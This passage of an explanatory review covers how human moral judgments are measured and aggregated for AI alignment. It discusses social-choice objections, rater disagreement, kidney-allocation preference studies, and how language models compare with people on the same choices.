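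Near-copies are a realistic problem because language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had a language model write descriptions of Paris and act as raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art. They then gave less weight to answers that were similar to others, and the rewards stayed roughly the same with or without the copies. They don't claim to know how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

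Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that people choose between near-copies almost at random, but in the example above, everyone prefers B to B′. If A had half the weight and B and B′ each had a quarter, B would still win narrowly.

### A test with real raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether different ways of handling disagreement among raters change how a model behaves. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did.

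The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets, each with a different way of handling disagreement, and trained seven language models on each set. They then measured how much toxicity fell in the models' responses.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
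| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different responses. More data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Using only unanimous cases did poorly, which is less surprising because that method discards most of the data.

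The experiment is good evidence that the choice of method affects a model's behaviour. It doesn't show which method is fairest, because a method can reduce toxicity more than the others without producing a compromise that the raters would accept. Ali and colleagues also didn't test the position paper's juries or simulated elections.

### Does voting replace moral theory?

Seth Baum (2020) objects in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single collective view for a machine to find. Designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision can change the result.

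Leaving out children under 15 excludes about a quarter of humanity. Leaving out future generations could allow an AI to use up resources that they will need. Measuring people's views is no easier, because an environmentalist who drives fast expresses different values on a questionnaire than in their driving. Combining views is also hard because some people hold values that they refuse to trade against anything else, and if two such values conflict, the designer has to overrule somebody.

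Designers can't avoid these decisions by having the machine hold a vote on them, because someone must first decide who may vote and how to count the votes. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which began with men voting to let women vote. Baum concludes that using society's views at most reduces how far designers impose their own. Designers still face decisions much like those involved in programming an ethical theory into the machine.

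Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, develop this objection and explicitly disagree with the position paper. They distinguish combining the views of different people from weighing the moral considerations in a case. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child but is an important historical document and is in the public domain. If the program counts the considerations for each option, keeping the post wins by two to one. If it compares only the most decisive consideration for each option, the options may tie.

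Someone has to decide how to do this weighing. Baum and Slavkovik argue that handing the question to the public "merely relocates" the problem and often hides it inside a trained model. They add that some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. If a person wants their own phone to block nude images, for example, other people's views on nudity are irrelevant. They don't reject voting, but they want designers to state and defend the moral assumptions behind it.

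Conitzer and colleagues write that designers must consider carefully who the stakeholders are, who should give feedback and how much weight each person's input should have. They also ask whether every rater should count equally, since some have more experience and some merely follow others.

They also explain why theory alone can't settle which rule to use. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any method of combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must either violate at least one of a few reasonable conditions or let one person dictate the outcome. One condition is that the collective order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two, which the Borda count violated when B′ changed the winner. Designers therefore have to give up some condition, but the theorem doesn't determine which one.

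The objection therefore shows that voting can't spare designers from moral theory, and the position paper gives little guidance on how to make the choices it lists. But voting could still be better than a theory the designer picks. People who disagree about whether heavy drinkers deserve a kidney may still agree that a clumsy copy of one answer shouldn't decide the matter. That agreement is itself a moral judgment, but it gives designers a reason to choose a rule that people on both sides can accept.

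### Manipulating the result

A voting rule can also give people a reason to misreport their views. In an example from the position paper, one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, for an average of 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the score that rater wanted. The median is 6 either way, so the rater would gain nothing by misreporting if the median were used. But Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty.

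Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes cruder methods. Designers could count only their allies or ask loaded questions. In the extreme case, someone could kill the people who hold rival values, and a system that follows the views of everyone alive would adopt the survivors' values. A milder case happened in 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned obscenities from a vocal minority of Twitter users because those who talked to it most had the most influence.

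Baum uses "manipulation" for anything that shifts society's values in a direction someone wants, including education, which is usually good. Designers therefore need a separate moral standard to tell good influence from bad. They can't get it from the vote, because the influence may already have changed how people vote.

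## 2024 to 2026: testing whether moral judgments can be measured and predicted

Researchers have to find out what people's moral judgments are before anyone can combine them. OpenAI has funded the Duke team to work on this. The grant became public in November 2024 through a tax filing by OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Currier (2024), in *OpenAI's funding into AI morality research*, cites press reports that it was worth $1 million over three years. Its aim is to predict human moral judgments when morally relevant features conflict in medicine, law and business, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Duke University moral algorithms funded by OpenAI*. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* gives 2025 as the end date, but Duke University's own record, *Making Moral AI*, lists the project as running from July 2022 to June 2026.

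Sinnott-Armstrong, who leads the project, reportedly told journalists that he was not allowed to talk about the work, but some of it has appeared. Three of the group's studies acknowledge funding from OpenAI and Duke: one on whether people's moral judgments are stable, one based on interviews, and one attempting to identify the rules people use to decide. All three are about kidneys rather than law or business.

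### How often people change their answers

Surveys of moral judgment usually ask each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated questions to the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 kidney cases, including six that appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeated cases harder to recognize. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, and the results include only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

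They designed three of the six cases to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard case from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years and is obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define response stability as the share of times that a participant gave their more frequent answer to a case. Someone who chose the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations was 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on each easy case but only 86 to 88% on the hard ones, and only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six cases. In the first study, only one of the supposedly hard cases really divided people, and stability on it was 90%. The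 abstract says that answers to controversial cases changed 10 to 18% of the time, but the figures for individual cases range from 10 to 14%.

This instability limits how accurate a model can be. If a model always gives one answer to a case, the best it can do is give each person's usual answer. If someone chooses A in 17 of 20 presentations, such a model will be wrong at least three times. Its highest possible accuracy on a case, averaged over the participants, therefore equals their average stability, which was 86% for the two patients above. More data or a better algorithm can't raise that limit. A model could exceed it only if its inputs included what had changed between sessions, such as the person's mood.

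That limit applies to models fitted to each person separately. A single model for everybody would have to choose A or B for all of them, and would be right at most 53% of the time. In this case, disagreement between people limits accuracy much more than individuals' inconsistency does.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In that same case, participants took 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9 seconds when they stuck to it. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since in one easy case the patients differed in all five features and answers were still 99% stable. But the repeated cases varied too little in how many features differed to rule out the kind of confusion that AID is supposed to correct.

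The best explanation for the inconsistent answers was that some decisions were close calls. The researchers used each participant's answers to estimate a score for each patient, and found that participants were less consistent when the two patients' scores were close (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). Part of this correlation may be an artifact, because the scores are based partly on the same inconsistent answers.

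A participant who wavers may also be indifferent, and so choose a different patient each time without changing their mind. A good model should then predict a tie. The 2020 kidney exchange algorithm couldn't have used such a prediction, because it treated even the slightest difference in score as decisive.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models of the same person would make the same choice, across every possible comparison. In the second study, they agreed 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while each model in the same-person comparison was trained on only one. Even when a simulated respondent always followed a fixed rule, models trained on different sessions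 agreed only 89% of the time. Having too few answers per session could therefore explain a little over half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person.

The researchers conclude that a single survey may be enough when the choice is clear or the stakes are low, but that policies on matters like kidney allocation shouldn't rest on questions asked only once. The study had few participants, who lived mostly in the United States and had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might waver more or less than these participants did.

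### Choosing the next question

The five features in the second study allow 5,760,000 comparisons. Active learning selects a few of them to ask about by fitting a model to the answers so far and using it to pick the next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examined two versions. One asks about a comparison as close as possible to the boundary between those where the model predicts A and those where it predicts B. The other, called Bayesian, keeps a range of candidate models and looks for a question on which their predictions differ.

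Suppose a person's answers so far fit two models. In one, a dependent counts as much as 5 extra years of life, and in the other as much as 15. Asking whether one dependent outweighs 10 years would distinguish the models, because only the second predicts that it does. Asking about 20 years wouldn't help, because both models predict that a dependent counts for less than that.

The method assumes that people's preferences stay the same during the survey, that their reasoning fits the form of the model, and that their answers contain little noise. Moral judgments may break all three assumptions. If the person in the example wavers on the 10-year question, the program may favour the wrong model and choose later questions badly. Active learning also selects close calls, which people answer least reliably.

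The researchers tested this on simulated respondents, comparing active learning with randomly chosen questions. When respondents wavered only on close decisions, the Bayesian version of active learning still learned faster. When their weights varied between answers, active learning helped only if the variation was small. It did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, when respondents changed their values drastically partway through and the cases had many features. It also lost its advantage when respondents reasoned very differently from how they were modeled, for instance by following a decision tree instead of a weighted sum.

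The stability results are fairly encouraging, since people seem to waver most when a decision is close. It is harder to learn from a survey whether people reason the way the models predict.

### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024. The interviewers asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. Participants said which patient features should count, then talked through three choices between patients. In the first choice, two features the participant cared about favored different patients. The other two choices came from the hard cases in the stability study.

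Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise didn't treat a feature as a simple quantity. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said that whether a patient has one child or two, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

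People also combined features in different ways. Some ranked the features and decided by the highest-ranked one on which the patients clearly differed. Others gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour, sometimes with extra weight for the important ones. The weight of one feature could depend on another; for example, two participants said that dependents matter only if the dependents or the patient are young.

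A standard weighted model misses much of this because its weights are fixed. A second child must count exactly as much as the first, and dependents must count the same whatever the patient's age. Still, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weighted features was closest to their own, although they could say which weights were larger but not what the weights were.

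Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions while they talked. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. The four changes of opinion differed from the wavering in the stability study because the participants had found a new reason. A system meant to predict considered judgments should probably use the later opinion.

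The interviews also revealed participants' reasons, which AID's proposed correction for ignorance would need. Some participants counted past drinking or smoking against patients because it might predict how well they would look after a new kidney, while others held patients responsible for what they had done. In a survey, both groups would choose the lighter drinker, so a program given only those choices couldn't identify whose answers to correct. The researchers did not then give participants facts about transplant outcomes to see who changed their mind.

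Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in these decisions, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a lot of human oversight. One liked the idea of leaving the "cold math" to a computer to avoid feeling guilty about the result. That is a reason to worry that doctors might not treat the program as only a second opinion.

The sample was small, and people's explanations may leave out considerations that actually drove their choices, as the researchers acknowledge.

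### Learning the rules people use

In September 2025 the group turned these findings into a new type of model. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, call a model cognitively faithful if it reproduces the way people decide as well as what they choose. Theirs works in two stages. It first "edits" each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or letting each additional unit count for less. Then it combines the edited values to compare the patients. In the version based on probabilities,

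P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)),

where S_A and S_B are the sums of each patient's edited features. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with e^S as the patient's score. If the editing stage only multiplies each feature by a weight, the result is logistic regression, the standard weighted model. The new model learns the editing rules from a person's choices instead of assuming them.

In an invented example, a person's edited value for dependents is 0 for none, 0.8 for one and 0.9 for two, and each year of life gained adds 0.05. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Patient B would gain 20 years and has one dependent, for a total of 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. The model gives A a 40% chance of being chosen. A weighted model that adds 0.45 for every dependent would lower B's total to 1.45 and raise A's chance to 49%, because it can't represent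 how little the second dependent matters to this person.

Cousins and colleagues tested the method on answers from 15 and 40 participants in the two stability studies, and on simulated people they programmed to use rules from the interviews. They trained a separate model for each person on 70% of that person's answers and tested it on the other 30%.

| Model | Accuracy, Study One | Accuracy, Study Two | Accuracy, simulated people |
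|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The new model clearly beat decision trees, but on real people's judgments it did no better than logistic regression in one study and only one percentage point better in the other. There may have been little room for improvement. Average stability across the six repeated cases in Study Two was 93%, although half of those cases were deliberately easy.

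Its main advantage is that people can read the rules it learns. In one participant's model, having any dependents mattered far more than how many, past crimes hardly counted, and years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression also showed that dependents mattered and crimes didn't, but it missed the other rules. These rules are plausible, given what people said in the interviews. However, the researchers confirmed that the method recovers the right rules for simulated people, whose rules they already knew, but not for real participants. A model can predict someone's choices well without using the same rules, so the next step would be to show participants the rules learned from their choices and ask whether they recognize them.

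The model also idealizes people's judgments slightly. For example, it assumes that swapping the two patients' positions never changes the choice, although people sometimes break such rules. Cousins and colleagues ask whether this makes the model fit people's actual reasoning or an idealized version of it, and leave the question to future work. Ignoring the patients' positions is an easy correction to defend, because hardly anyone would say that a patient deserves the kidney more for being on the left.

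### Asking language models

All these methods describe each patient as a short list of numbers. Language models can now work from plain words, which the 2017 plan assumed machines couldn't do. They can read a case and choose a patient without special training, but they may not choose as people do.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. John Dickerson had worked on the original kidney exchange study, but this research came from Mozilla AI and Pennsylvania State University rather than Duke. The team tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. None of these is still among the leading models, so current ones may not make the same errors.

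When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. They agreed less often when the difference was in number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. The models also weighed features against each other differently than people did. In the 28 comparisons from the original kidney study, many models put light drinking ahead of youth, while people on the whole put youth first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when the older one was healthier and drank less, a case in which people had chosen the older patient.

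On the hard cases from the stability study, most models often chose the patient whom the majority of people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and future working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. These disagreements are hard to call errors when the human majority was as small as 53%.

More seriously, the models' answers varied far less than people's. Across 14 cases, 17% of human answers went against the majority, whereas each model departed from its own usual answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. One hospital might welcome a consistent adviser, but if many hospitals used the same model, its answer to a contested question would become the policy in all of them, and the people who disagree would have no influence on it.

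The models also rarely expressed indecision. People given the option to flip a coin took it fairly often in nearly every kind of case, but the models almost never did, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people.

**Training on human choices.** Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, giving them extra training on the answers of 132 people who had each judged 40 cases. They trained the models on 30 of each person's answers and tested them on the other 10. The best model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when it had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers scored 78% and 64%, so the language model's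 general knowledge gave it little or no advantage when the cases were short lists of features. The fine-tuned models' scores are not comparable with the 90% for individual models, because their input did not identify the person and they had to make the same prediction for everyone who judged a given case.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since different people are undecided about different cases. A program would have to learn from a particular surgeon's own answers to predict when that surgeon would hesitate.
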